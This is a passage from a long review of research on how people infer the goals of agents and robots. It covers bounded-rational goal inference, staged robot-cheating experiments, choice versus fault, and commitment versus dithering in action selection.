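The softmax formula treats mistakes as separate slips, each with its own small probability. People often go wrong in a more consistent way. Someone who has forgotten her ticket may walk all the way to the station without a careless step, then turn round. Her goal hasn't changed, and "noise" is a poor description of the whole walk.

The formula also requires the observer to know the best way to reach every possible goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that agents plan perfectly. Its computer observer models the agent as looking only a limited way ahead, carrying out a partial plan that gets it somewhere promising, and then planning again from there. How far the agent looks varies at random, with very short and very long searches both unlikely.

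The program keeps a collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As new actions arrive, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted them. It works out the next part of a plan only when the agent reaches the end of the current part or something unexpected happens. This saves a lot of computing, because the program doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

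To compare the program with people, the researchers used a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens only one door. In one sequence the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors, but it picks up only one key and has to turn back for another. At first the program favours the yellow gem as the likely goal, but it switches to blue when the agent turns back. This correction reveals the goal better than anything the agent had done before.

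Eight people judged this sequence and nine others, and six of the ten contained inefficient or failed plans. Across all ten, the program's judgements correlated at 0.89 with theirs, against 0.51 for a softmax observer. In the sequence where the agent turns back, the figures were 0.99 and 0.80. The softmax observer kept giving the yellow gem a high probability after the turn, because it treats undoing a few steps as ordinary noise. The sample is very small, and the researchers describe this as a pilot study.

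*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, a later project by Alanqary, Lin and colleagues from the same group, used more people and allowed for more kinds of mistake. It modelled an observer who expects poor plans, slips in carrying them out, and temporary confusion about the goal itself. For example, someone who means to spell "cower" with lettered blocks might start building "cwoer".

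Observers can tell these mistakes apart partly by how far the agent goes before it corrects itself. If a man takes one step out of his front door and turns back for his keys, he may have just taken a step too many. If he gets as far as the bus stop, he probably left without thinking about his keys.

Alanqary and colleagues analysed the judgements of 18 people who watched the gem maze and 27 who watched someone stack blocks. In one maze sequence, the agent uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, which leaves the gem permanently out of reach. People recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the door. The softmax observer instead assigned less probability to the red gem and more to the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still get. In the spelling sequence, people settled on "cower" once all its letters were in the stack, even though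 they were in the wrong order. The softmax observer assigned equal probability to "cower" and "power" until the agent had corrected the spelling.

Overall, the full model had correlations of 0.88 and 0.89 with people's judgements in the two settings. But simpler models did slightly better on sequences that contained only slips, and the softmax observer did well when a bad plan with the blocks added only one or two moves. The researchers also adjusted every model separately to each sequence, because they reasoned that people adapt to the individual they are watching. The high correlations would be more impressive if the same adjustment had worked for all the sequences.

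These studies add another way to interpret a switch. An agent that stops what it is doing and turns back may have had the same goal throughout and only just discovered a flaw in its plan. An observer who can see the locked door has a good chance of working this out.

### Observers who revise their view of the agent when surprised

An observer who considered every possible mistake, belief and goal at every moment would have an enormous amount to work out. In *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Pöppel and Kopp (2018) suggest that she could start with the simplest view of the agent and give it up only when it stops working.

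Their computer observer begins by assuming that the agent knows where its goal is and how to get there. After each action, it calculates a surprise score from the probability it had given that action, much as in the example of the robot laying out forks, and adds the score to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the observer compares its initial view with two other simple ones: that the agent knows the maze but not which exit is right, and that it knows the exit but not the maze. It adopts whichever makes the whole path least surprising. The threshold then rises by 50%, so that the observer doesn't keep changing its view.

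The process resembles the one in event segmentation theory, where prediction errors lead people to replace their model of the current activity, except that here the observer replaces its view of what the agent knows.

Pöppel and Kopp tried this on 687 recordings of people steering a smiley face through mazes. In some mazes, participants could see everything. In others, they saw four identical exits and learned the colour of each only when they had a clear line of sight to it. In the rest, they knew where the exit was but could see only up to three squares of the maze around them. The observer that changed its view had an average surprise score of 34, compared with 44 for one that considered all the possibilities at once (lower is better). The second observer also needed about 20 times as much computing per action.

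In one recording, a participant walked up to an exit, saw that it was the wrong colour, and turned away. Turning away was sensible, but an observer who assumed that she knew where she was going could not explain it. Surprise rose sharply when she turned, at the 34th action, but the program did not select the right explanation until the 64th because another explanation had a lower total surprise up to that point.

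The study shows that the method can handle real human behaviour, which included some paths that none of the models could explain. The people in the study were the agents, so it doesn't show that human observers infer goals this way.

### What the viewers took for granted

The experiments with aliens, gems and blocks all made goals much easier to infer. People watched small, simple worlds from above, with the agent's whole surroundings in view. They also had a short list of possible goals, except in the third maze experiment, where they saw only the final goal and had to infer any errands. A person watching a robot in a hospital corridor has no such list and may not be able to see what the robot has just detected.

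Bayes' rule compares only the goals on the observer's list, so one of them will usually come out ahead even if they all fit the behavior badly. In the line example, an observer who allows for A, B and changes of mind, but not for a random device, would be 91% sure by the end of the alternating path that the agent currently wants B.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people inferred goals partly because they had been told the aliens were intelligent. Outside the laboratory, an observer may first have to decide whether something has goals at all. They propose adding a level to the model, at which the observer decides whether the movement is intentional before inferring a particular goal. They also assume that the agent knows its surroundings completely, so their model observer can't explain a turn by something the agent has just learned.

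People seem to use such explanations when they watch a less tidy agent. In *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether an agent could predict how it would look to an observer. They trained a simulated agent by trial and error to fetch either apples or pears, and asked 11 students to judge from its movements which fruit was its goal. The analysis left out two students who had been influenced by where the agent started.

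The predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the students' judgements when the agent went straight to a fruit, and 0.46 when it first headed for one fruit and then turned away. Some students gasped at the turn. They said the agent seemed not to have noticed the pear or to be losing sight of it, so they were explaining the switch by what the agent knew.

In these episodes the agent also paused more often and turned one way and then the other, much like the alternating agent on the line. Some students reported that this inconsistency made them anxious and that they found it hard to choose between apples and pears. Fukuchi and colleagues suggest that these students may have begun to doubt that the agent wanted either fruit, and so rated the two about equally likely. The students responded with a slider between the two fruits, so they could not answer "neither".

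## Why some switches look like choices and others like faults

People who watch a machine outside the laboratory may also conclude that it has no goal. When a robot abandons a task, one person may say it has decided to do something else, and another that it has broken down.

### Reasons and causes

When people think someone acted on purpose, they explain the action by her reasons, meaning what she wanted and believed when she chose it, as in "she sat down because she wanted a rest." Otherwise they look for a cause that bypassed her choices, as in "she sat down because her knee gave way." People explain machines in both ways too. They may say that a robot left a room because it wanted to recharge, or because a faulty sensor sent it through the wrong door.

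Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, argue that when people say someone intends to do something, they think of her desires and beliefs as feeding into reasoning, which produces an intention that leads directly to action. As she reasons, the person considers whether she is able to do the thing and whether she wants something else more. Someone who would like to climb a mountain on Saturday doesn't yet intend to, because she may have a better plan for that day.

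To test this, they asked 206 students to fill in missing verbs. One sentence was about a man called Carl making a large donation to charity. When the sentence came after his reason for giving, to look generous to his relatives, 97% of the students chose a verb of intention, such as "decided" or "planned". When the sentence went on to say that he knew little about charities, so that he still seemed to be thinking it over, only 43% did. A story about a woman buying risky shares gave similar results (89% and 30%).

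These sentences were about people and spelled out the reasoning, which someone watching a robot has to supply herself. If Malle and Knobe are right, a switch should look like a choice when she can think of a desire that the new activity would satisfy and of something that made this desire take priority at that moment. She can easily think of both if the robot stops laying the table when the doorbell rings and drives to the front door. If it drives to a blank wall and stays there, she will probably start to wonder whether its sensors are faulty.

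### A robot that changes its hand

Researchers can use rock-paper-scissors to stage a small switch with an obvious motive. A robot shows rock, the player shows paper, and the robot changes its hand to scissors.

Short and colleagues tried this at Yale in 2010 with a humanoid robot called Nico. *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, a set of teaching slides by Hart, one of the experimenters, outlines the design. One group played 20 ordinary rounds. With a second group, the robot cheated on 3 rounds by announcing that it had won when it had lost. With the third, it changed its gesture to win.

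People spoke more words to the robot when it cheated, which the experimenters took as a sign that people saw it as an agent. They also treated it as more of an agent when it changed its hand than when it only made a false claim, according to *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), which reports a later, similar experiment. Counting words is an indirect measure, since people also talk to machines they don't see as agents.

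People may have reacted differently to the two kinds of cheating because one looks more like a fault and the other more like a choice. A robot that wrongly claims victory may have misread the player's hand, but a fault is a less likely explanation when the robot changes its gesture to a winning one. The experiment did not test whether this was why people's reactions differed.

In 2015, Litoiu and colleagues kept the changed gesture but varied who gained from it. The robot cheated to win, to lose, to tie from a losing position, or to tie from a winning one. Yasuda and colleagues report that people were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition, and that this held both at the time and later.

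The robot changed its hand in every condition, so sudden movement alone can't explain the result. The laboratory's grant summary on Grantome gives the same conclusion, that people respond selectively to cheating and not to every motion that changes the outcome. According to the summary, people in the earlier experiment also kept the impression that they were dealing with a social agent when they had evidence against it.

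A robot that turned a loss into a tie also benefited, but people were less inclined to see it as an agent than a robot that cheated to win. Perhaps the motive has to be obvious, and it is less obvious with a tie because few people play for one.

### Motive, harm or bad manners

In rock-paper-scissors, the player loses whenever the robot wins, so the experiment by Litoiu and colleagues can't show whether people noticed that the robot had a motive or that it had harmed them. People tend to blame bad events on an outside agent, and a player who has just lost a round unfairly could blame the robot. Litoiu and colleagues preferred another explanation, that humans have evolved a "cheating detector" to protect themselves from exploitation.

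Breaking a social rule might also be enough to make a robot seem to have a mind. If a man puts an empty carton in a bin, an onlooker can explain it by the rule that rubbish goes there, but if he drops it in the street, the onlooker has to explain it by something about him, such as laziness. On this view, a robot that swears should seem to have a mind for the same reason as a robot that cheats.

Yasuda and colleagues tested the idea with 80 people, who each played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot that an experimenter controlled from another room. The robot played normally for 10 rounds, did something odd the first two times it lost in the next 10, and then played normally again. Each group of 20 players saw a different odd behavior. The robot either changed its hand to win, swore, told the player that they still "suck at this game", or said it needed to stretch its hand and then opened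 and closed it.

Players reacted strongly to the swearing and the insult, but mostly with amusement. Cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise. Players whose robot cheated spoke 35% of all their words during the two odd rounds, compared with 15% for the insult, 10% for the swearing and 6.5% for the stretch. Two rounds out of 30 are 6.7% of the game, so players talked about as much during the stretch rounds as during any others.

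After the game, players described the robot in writing, and raters who didn't know which version each player had met judged whether the descriptions treated it as an agent. The descriptions did so significantly more often when the robot cheated than when it stretched, and they mentioned beliefs, intentions and desires more often. One player complained of the robot's "callousness" in rigging the game and its "smug attitude".

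The researchers concluded that cheating has an effect that other rude behaviour doesn't, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. In the written descriptions, all three kinds of bad behaviour led to more talk of agency than stretching did, and cheating did not differ significantly from swearing or insults. With 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of swearing. The robot also repeated its curse or insult word for word, which may have made it seem more mechanical the second time.

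The stretch was the closest the study came to a change of activity, since the robot stopped playing, did something unrelated and then returned to the game. Players took it calmly, perhaps because the robot had announced a harmless reason.

The timing and aim of the robot's cheating may have helped make it look deliberate. Suppose that its hand had been faulty and twitched at random in two rounds. If the robot lost a third of its rounds, both twitches would fall on losing rounds one time in nine. After a loss, a random twitch into one of the other two gestures produces the winning one half the time, so both twitches would do so one time in four. A fault would therefore produce the same pattern as cheating in about one game in 36, whereas a robot that was cheating on purpose would produce it every time. A player who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should end up about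 97% sure that the robot was cheating.

A single winning change would be much weaker evidence, at 6 to 1. Repeating a switch can therefore make it look more deliberate, as long as it keeps serving the same purpose.

### Watching somebody else get cheated

Harm to the player is a less likely explanation when the person judging the robot isn't playing. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed people videos of a man playing the board game Battleship against an opponent called Kevin, who was either another man or a robot. Each viewer saw Kevin play one game honestly and cheat in another, by moving a ship out of the line of fire and calling the shot a miss. After exclusions, 87 people had watched the human Kevin and 92 the robot. The table gives their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

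| Rating | Honest human | Cheating human | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |

Cheating made both players look more intentional, though the viewers had lost nothing themselves. The wrongdoing itself may still explain this. Ullman and colleagues point to earlier research in which people judged immoral acts more intentional than morally neutral ones.

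The effect on intentionality was smaller for the robot, but the difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09). The honest robot already scored 4.91, well above the middle of the scale, so viewers evidently didn't need misbehaviour to see its moves as intentional. Ullman and colleagues warn that people may have found the intentionality question confusing, since the answers didn't fit earlier findings well.

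Cheating made the human look slightly less intelligent and the robot slightly more intelligent. Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers compared each player with others of its kind. Cheating at Battleship is unremarkable for a man but surprising for a robot.

A robot can seem dishonest even without a clear motive. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie misstated how many items students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. A counting error would explain this, and a robot has no use for $20. Yet most of the students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% of the 40 students held it at least somewhat morally accountable, though less so than a person. So harm may be enough to make some people treat a mistake as a choice.

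### When odd behaviour looks like a fault

People readily see purpose in very simple movements. Yasuda and colleagues describe studies from the 1940s in which Michotte found that a square looked alive, as if it wanted something, when it darted away as another approached. The impression faded once the shapes stopped moving towards particular goals. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers made up long stories about the shapes and gave them personalities (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019, *When robots appear to have a mind*).

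Abrupt behaviour alone doesn't necessarily make a machine seem to have a mind. Michotte's square moved abruptly when it could be seen as running away from another square. Without the other square, the same movement might look like a glitch in the film.

Robots that get stuck make a different impression. In *Help, Anyone?*, Bajones, Weiss and Vincze (2016) asked 38 people to build Lego models in pairs with help from HOBBIT, a 140 cm tall robot that showed them instructions and carried bricks between their desks. A hidden experimenter steered it. The robot worked properly for the first ten minutes. During the next twenty, it got lost, stopped short of the person who had called it, or bumped into something on every second trip. It then worked properly for another ten.

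Each time it failed, the robot told the pair what was wrong and asked for a push. In all 112 cases someone helped, although one pair did so only after an experimenter told them to follow the robot's instructions. Some people got up before the robot asked.

After each phase, participants rated how intelligent the robot seemed from 1 to 5. Among pairs with different roles, the average fell from 3.69 to 3.28 when the robot malfunctioned, then rose to 3.82. Among pairs with the same role, it fell from 3.77 to 3.43, then rose to 3.83. The differences were not statistically significant, and Bajones and colleagues suggest that faults people can fix may do little harm to a robot's reputation.

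That is a generous interpretation. Perceived intelligence dropped by about half a standard deviation in both groups and recovered when the robot worked again. Bajones and colleagues attribute the lack of significance mainly to the small sample. The study can't rule out a moderate fall in perceived intelligence, and it gives some reason to expect one. Likability fell slightly in one group and rose slightly in the other.

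People also disagreed about what they had seen. Three considered the robot's behaviour unexpected but not a malfunction, and five considered it a malfunction but not unexpected. At least some observers therefore judge whether behaviour is surprising separately from whether it is a fault.

### What could reconcile the findings

The results conflict less than they first appear to, because some researchers asked whether a robot has intentions and others asked how clever it is. A dog that barks at its own reflection looks foolish, but it still seems to want the dog it sees to leave. Likewise, a robot that gets lost on its way to somebody's desk can seem to be trying to get there and doing it badly.

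The InStance Test, a survey that measures whether people see a robot's behaviour as intentional or mechanical, comes closer to the distinction between a choice and a fault. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind of its own* describes experiments in which the survey's designers used it with iCub, a humanoid robot. People responded to 34 scenarios before and after spending time with the robot, which in some experiments made no eye contact and beeped. Giving the same survey to people who had watched a robot cheat and people who had watched one get stuck would allow a fairer comparison.

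Observers could also see a motive for the cheating robots, which had something to gain, but not for HOBBIT, which had nothing to gain from driving into furniture. Motive is the best supported of the possible explanations, because Litoiu and colleagues varied who benefited while keeping the same kind of movement. But their experiment did not separate the robot's gain from the player's loss. A further test could have a robot change its hand in a game where it wins a point without taking one from the player. If people still saw it as an agent, harm to the player could not be the explanation.

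None of these experiments tested repetition directly. Yasuda's robot misbehaved twice with every participant, and HOBBIT failed many times with every participant, so we can't tell from either study what effect one more odd episode would have. Repetition also seems likely to strengthen either impression, choice or fault. A robot looks more like it is cheating if it changes its hand after every loss, and more like it can't detect a chair if it bumps into the same one every time.

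Yasuda and colleagues also did not vary the timing, since all the odd behaviour followed a loss. A robot that switched away from a winning hand would be a useful comparison. Litoiu and colleagues included robots that gave up a win, but in their study the timing and the outcome changed together.

Other studies have tested more directly how observers' existing beliefs about a machine affect their judgments of it. Ullman and colleagues compared a human and a robot doing the same thing, and found that cheating made the human seem less intelligent and the robot more so. Bajones and colleagues cite earlier work in which people blamed a robot more for its failures when it was more autonomous. Kasparov's search for a purpose behind a bug fits these findings, because he already thought the chess computer was clever.

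All of these machines were toys, robots or shapes with a visible body. A program that edits files has no hands or wheels to watch. Its users may still look for a motive when it switches activity, but they have fewer signs of a physical fault that could explain the switch instead.

### Agent or device

An observer who is deciding whether a switch is a choice or a fault is also deciding what kind of thing she is watching. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes explaining a system by its physical workings from explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, but physics does. By contrast, a mechanical description of a program that plays the board game Go would be a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

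Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They call a system a device if a direct rule from inputs to outputs describes it, and an agent if a goal that it pursues describes it. If the two are equally likely to begin with, then after watching the system

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The observer compares how well each description predicts what the system did. The previous section's random device on a line was a very simple case, because it always had the same chance of going either way. Orseau and colleagues allow for devices that react to their surroundings.

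The experiment used a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle could move up, down, left or right. A device reacts to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. There are six kinds of square and four possible last moves, so a device can face 24 situations, and it has a habitual response to each. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and usually takes the best step towards it.

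The researchers scored each description by how badly it fitted the triangle's path, so a lower score is better. The score is minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability. A difference of 1 means the lower-scoring description is about 2.7 times more likely than the other, and a difference of 10 means it is about 22,000 times more likely.

| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
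|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle's poor route to the balloon took nearly twice as long as necessary. The triangle was still classed as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple set of reactions would have got the triangle there.

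The score of 30.3 for the path with the switch depends on letting the agent change its goal. If the observer assumes that the goal is fixed, the agent's score rises to 92.1, which is much worse than the device's 64.5. So two observers of the same path should reach opposite conclusions, with the one who allows for changes of goal almost certain that the triangle is an agent and the other almost certain that it is a device. The conclusion also depended on this assumption in the line example, but the device here reacts sensibly to walls and balloons, which makes it closer to what people mean by a machine.

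A change of goal still makes a triangle look less like an agent. Orseau and colleagues set the chance of a switch at step *t* to 1/(*t* + 1) and divide it equally among the four balloons, so a switch to a particular balloon at step 20 has a probability of 1/84. The agent can offset this by moving efficiently afterwards. If only one of the four moves leads towards the new goal, an agent is up to four times as likely to make that move as a triangle that moves at random. Three such steps give a factor of 64 and four give 256, so the agent needs about four good steps to offset the switch. An agent that switches back and forth every couple of steps never takes enough good steps between switches to do this.

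The random path was given a 92% probability of coming from a device, but the device description was only the better of two poor fits. Assuming that all four directions were equally likely at every step would have scored 138.6, which is better than both. An observer who considers only agents with goals and devices with habits can therefore be fairly confident in the wrong description.

Orseau and colleagues did not test whether people's judgements match these calculations, but they suggest doing so. The scores also depend on which devices the observer can imagine. An engineer who knows that a worn wheel pulls to the left has an excellent device description of a robot that keeps drifting left. An owner who doesn't know about the wheel may instead explain the drift by saying that the robot likes the left side of the corridor.

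### Distraction, opportunity and intention

Some researchers have tried to define intentional action by observable signs, without assuming that the agent has a mind. *The structure of intentional action*, by Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, lists five. For example, an action looks more intentional if the agent had real alternatives, if the agent's earlier actions help to predict it, and if the agent went ahead despite distractions. Someone who walks past a $20 bill on her way to work shows more commitment to getting there than someone who stops to pick it up. Choosing by rolling a die involves many alternatives but is not normally a sign of intention.

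If this is right, a switch to whatever has just appeared in front of a robot should look less intentional than a switch that follows from something it did ten minutes earlier. But an observer may not have seen that earlier action. The proposal is theoretical and leaves open whether people use these signs when they watch a machine.

An investigator who can examine the machine can go further. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for deciding whether, for example, a self-driving car hit a pedestrian by accident. The investigator calculates the lowest and highest probability of a collision that any reasonable way of driving could have produced, then compares the car's own driving with that range. If the range is 10% to 90% and the car's driving gave 80%, it was seven eighths of the way from the minimum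 to the maximum, which is evidence that it was driving towards the collision. If the range is only 48% to 52%, the car had almost no influence on the outcome, so even driving at the maximum would reveal little about its intentions.

When the result is unclear, Cano Córdoba and colleagues repeat the calculation for similar situations, such as one in which the pedestrian was visible earlier. An observer can do a rough version of this by watching whether a robot makes the same switch when it has nothing to gain. The full method needs a model of everything relevant that could have happened. Engineers can build one for a simulated street, but building one for a program that can browse the web freely would be much harder.

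## How re-deciding at every step causes abrupt switches, and how commitment prevents them

An agent may keep changing activity simply because it chooses too often. Each choice may have been the best one available at that moment, and an engineer who inspects the agent may find nothing broken.

Action selection is how an agent decides which of its possible activities to carry out now. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery and a dirty carpet has to choose between charging and cleaning. The obvious method is to score every activity, carry out the one with the highest score, and score them all again a moment later. This lets the agent react at once when something important happens. But being half done adds nothing to an activity's score, so a tiny change in the scores can end it.

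### Activities built one at a time

Sengers (2004), in *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents*, argued that this method makes agents hard to understand. The essay draws on her work from the late 1990s. She uses "schizophrenia" to describe agents whose behavior is fragmented, though she calls the term loaded.

Engineers traditionally divided an agent by function, with one part for vision, another for language and another for planning. Behaviour-based designs instead divide it by activity, so foraging is one unit and sleeping is another, each with the sensing and movement it needs. A programmer can therefore write and test the foraging unit without thinking about the sleeping unit.

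Both designs tend to fail where the parts meet. An agent divided by function might speak a word that it cannot understand. An agent divided by activity may forage and sleep well, but it keeps re-choosing whichever activity is best at the moment. Sengers describes the result as "short dalliances" in shallow behaviours, with abrupt changes from one to the next.

The problem grows with the number of activities. She reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks considered it a challenge for the field to combine more than a dozen behaviours in one agent. An agent with 12 activities has 132 possible switches between them, and an agent with 24 has 552. Nobody is likely to check by hand that all of them look sensible.

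People watching the agent don't know that its activities come from separate units. They see the activities in sequence and try to work out how each relates to the one before. Sengers says that abrupt breaks make the activities seem unrelated, and that often they are.

Her diagnosis is based on experience of building agents and on ideas about how people understand one another, not on counts of switches or comparisons of designs. She describes two problems that need different solutions, since an agent can switch too often and it can switch without showing why. Her remedy was to add visible cues that connect one activity to the next, which helps show why the agent switched. Commitment, a tendency to continue with a chosen goal even when another has become slightly better, helps reduce the number of switches.

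### A creature that is hungry and thirsty

Dithering is rapid switching back and forth between activities of nearly equal value. Even a creature with only two needs can dither. Suppose its hunger is 50 and its thirst is 49, where higher numbers are worse. At each time step it can either eat or drink. The need it serves falls by 3, and the other rises by 1.

One version of the creature always serves the larger need. A second version keeps serving the same need until the other is larger by 10 or more. The table shows what each version does in the first six ticks, with its hunger and thirst afterwards in brackets.

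| Tick | Always serves the larger need | Waits for a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eats (47, 50) | Eats (47, 50) |
| 2 | Drinks (48, 47) | Eats (44, 51) |
| 3 | Eats (45, 48) | Eats (41, 52) |
| 4 | Drinks (46, 45) | Drinks (42, 49) |
| 5 | Eats (43, 46) | Drinks (43, 46) |
| 6 | Drinks (44, 43) | Drinks (44, 43) |

Over 24 ticks, the first version switches 23 times and the second switches 4 times. One bite makes thirst the larger need, and one sip makes hunger the larger need again.

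Both versions end up with a hunger of 26 and a thirst of 25, so the switching leaves the first no worse off, but only because the food and water are in the same place. Suppose that each switch takes one tick of walking, during which both needs rise by 1. The first version now eats, walks, drinks and walks back, which leaves it exactly as hungry and thirsty as when it started, so it could repeat this cycle forever without making progress. The second version walks three times in 24 ticks and ends with a hunger of 38 and a thirst of 25.

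The first version followed its rule perfectly, but an observer would probably not guess this. In the earlier example of an agent on a line, coin-flipping explained strict alternation about 213 times better than changing goals did. An observer who reasons the same way about the creature would conclude that it has no goal, when it is actually pursuing two.

A wider margin reduces the switching further, but the creature neglects one need for longer. With a margin of 40, it would eat for 11 ticks while its thirst climbed from 49 to 60. If a thirst of 60 is dangerous, the creature would be safer switching back and forth between eating and drinking.

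### Borrowing persistence from animals

Real animals also have to eat and drink, and they manage it without dithering much. In his doctoral thesis on building virtual animals, *Old Tricks, New Dogs* (1997), Blumberg looked for solutions in ethology, the study of how animals behave in their natural surroundings. Ethologists generally agree that animals pursue one main goal at a time and tend to keep at it until they satisfy it. But an animal will often break off when it unexpectedly gets a chance to do something else.

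To explain this persistence, ethologists proposed that activities inhibit one another. While an animal is eating, its tendency to drink is suppressed, and the hungrier it is, the stronger the suppression. The inhibitory gain determines how strong this effect is at a given level of hunger. If the gain is close to 1, the animal switches to drinking once its thirst slightly exceeds its hunger. If the gain is 2, an animal with a hunger of 20 doesn't switch until its thirst passes 40. The gain serves the same purpose as the margin in the example above, but it is a ratio.

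Blumberg tried different gains on a simulated hamster in an enclosure with food and water. To eat or drink, the hamster had to explore until it sensed what it needed, go there, and position its head, so switching took time. With gains of about 1.5, it dithered between eating and drinking. With much higher gains, it spent longer on each activity before switching and satisfied both needs sooner.

A hamster with high gains could get stuck looking for food that isn't there. The system therefore also has a "level of interest", which falls while an activity continues and lets less urgent activities take over. In a second simulation, the enclosure contained no food or water. The hamster's hunger was twice its thirst, and its need to clean itself was half its thirst. The hamster alternated between looking for food and looking for water, and occasionally stopped to clean itself. Without the falling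 level of interest, it would have searched for food indefinitely.

Someone watching this hamster abandon one search after another might easily mistake its behavior for dithering if she didn't know that the enclosure was empty. An observer can't tell from the number of switches alone whether an agent's action selection is poor.

In a third simulation, the hamster came across water while looking for food. Blumberg varied the limit on how much the nearby water could influence its decision. With a low limit, the hamster walked past and drank after it had eaten, and with a high limit it stopped to drink. A designer has to set this limit to suit the creature's circumstances. A desert animal, for instance, should probably drink any water it finds.

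The same system controlled Silas, a virtual dog that Blumberg and others demonstrated to the public hundreds of times. Blumberg reports that Silas rarely if ever dithered or persisted for too long, and that visitors rarely asked why the dog had done something. This is encouraging, but it is the builder's own impression, and he had no version of Silas without persistence for comparison. He also designed the dog to show its mood through posture and movement, which may have helped visitors understand its behaviour as much as the persistence did.

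### Intention as a commitment

An agent with a switching margin favours its current activity but still compares its options at every tick. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave commitment a larger role in his work on human intention. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) summarises his account, in which forming an intention settles the question of what to do. A woman can want both to go climbing on Saturday and to stay in bed, but she can't sensibly intend both. Once she intends to climb, she no longer reconsiders staying in bed at each step of getting ready.

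Relying on a decision she has already made saves her a lot of thought. It also lets her make plans with gaps in them. She can book a train to the mountains before choosing a route, because she knows she will be there. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who has no plans for next week but has already decided to fly to Paris for the next Olympics and then visit the Louvre.

Commitment also lets other people rely on a decision. Cheng and colleagues ask whether the reader would rather have dinner with someone who promises to come or someone who will come depending on how much she wants dinner and how bad the traffic is. The second person may be perfectly rational, but she is hard to make plans with.

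Bratman's notion of commitment allows people to reconsider when they learn something new. People also abandon intentions through weakness of will, as with most New Year's resolutions.

### Two restaurants and a push

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people commit to goals even when nobody asks them to and it makes them less efficient. Participants steered a hungry character around a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants. The instructions were to get there as quickly and in as few steps as possible, and did not mention intention or commitment.

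The researchers compared people with a computer model that maximises its expected reward. It uses the same softmax formula as the inverse-planning models, so it occasionally makes mistakes. Its choice at each step depends only on its current position and how far away the restaurants are, not on which restaurant it was approaching a moment ago.

In the first experiment, 50 students each played ten rounds, with the character starting equally far from both restaurants. The researchers told them that the character had a 10% chance at every step of drifting into a random neighbouring square. This was true for the first nine rounds. In the tenth, the program waited until the character first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, then pushed it one square in the opposite direction, so that the other restaurant was now closer. In questionnaires afterwards, none of the students said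 they had suspected anything.

Of the 50 students, 35 still went to the restaurant they had originally chosen. The model did so in none of its 50 runs. Cheng and colleagues call the students' behavior goal perseverance. On such a grid, the push leaves the original restaurant only two steps farther away than the other, so these students lost little efficiency by sticking with it. But they had nothing to gain, since both restaurants were equally good.

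In the first nine rounds, some accidental drifts left the character equally far from both restaurants. Students then continued to their original choice in 30 of 41 cases, and the model did so in 26 of 52. Other accidental drifts in these rounds left the original restaurant farther away. Students still went there in 12 of 14 cases, and the model in none of 10.

Students who took more steps before revealing their choice were more likely to stick to it. Cheng and colleagues interpret the extra steps as time spent deciding, as they would expect if forming an intention takes thought. But the students chose when to reveal their choice, so some other difference between students or rounds may explain the link.

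### Closing off the alternative

The second experiment tested for what Cheng and colleagues call self-binding, a mild version of Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. They added barriers to the grid to create a crossroads, where one path led to only one restaurant and the other kept both within reach. The paths were equally efficient, so the reward-maximising model predicted no preference between them.

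A new group of 20 students did have a preference, but it depended on how long they had been walking. They took the path with a single destination 65% of the time when the crossroads came after two steps, 86% after four steps, and 80% after six. When they reached the crossroads immediately or after one step, the figure was about 43% or 44%, which did not differ reliably from an even split.

In the last round, just after the character had revealed its destination, the program pushed it back to a point equally far from both restaurants. Nineteen of the 20 students resumed their original course, while the model did so in 11 of 20 runs.

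The researchers then repeated the crossroads test in a preregistered online experiment. In one group, 31 people chose between a path that led to only one restaurant and a path that kept two within reach. They took the one-restaurant path 64% of the time when they reached the crossroads after four steps, but only 34% of the time when they started there, so they apparently preferred to keep their options open before they had made up their minds. Another 30 people saw nearly the same map, with the restaurants moved slightly so that either path kept both within reach. They chose the two paths about equally often, which makes it unlikely that people simply liked the look of one path.

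The preference was weaker online (64%) than in the laboratory (86%). The online participants used new maps and played only a few rounds, so it is hard to say which figure is more typical.

### Planning one goal ahead

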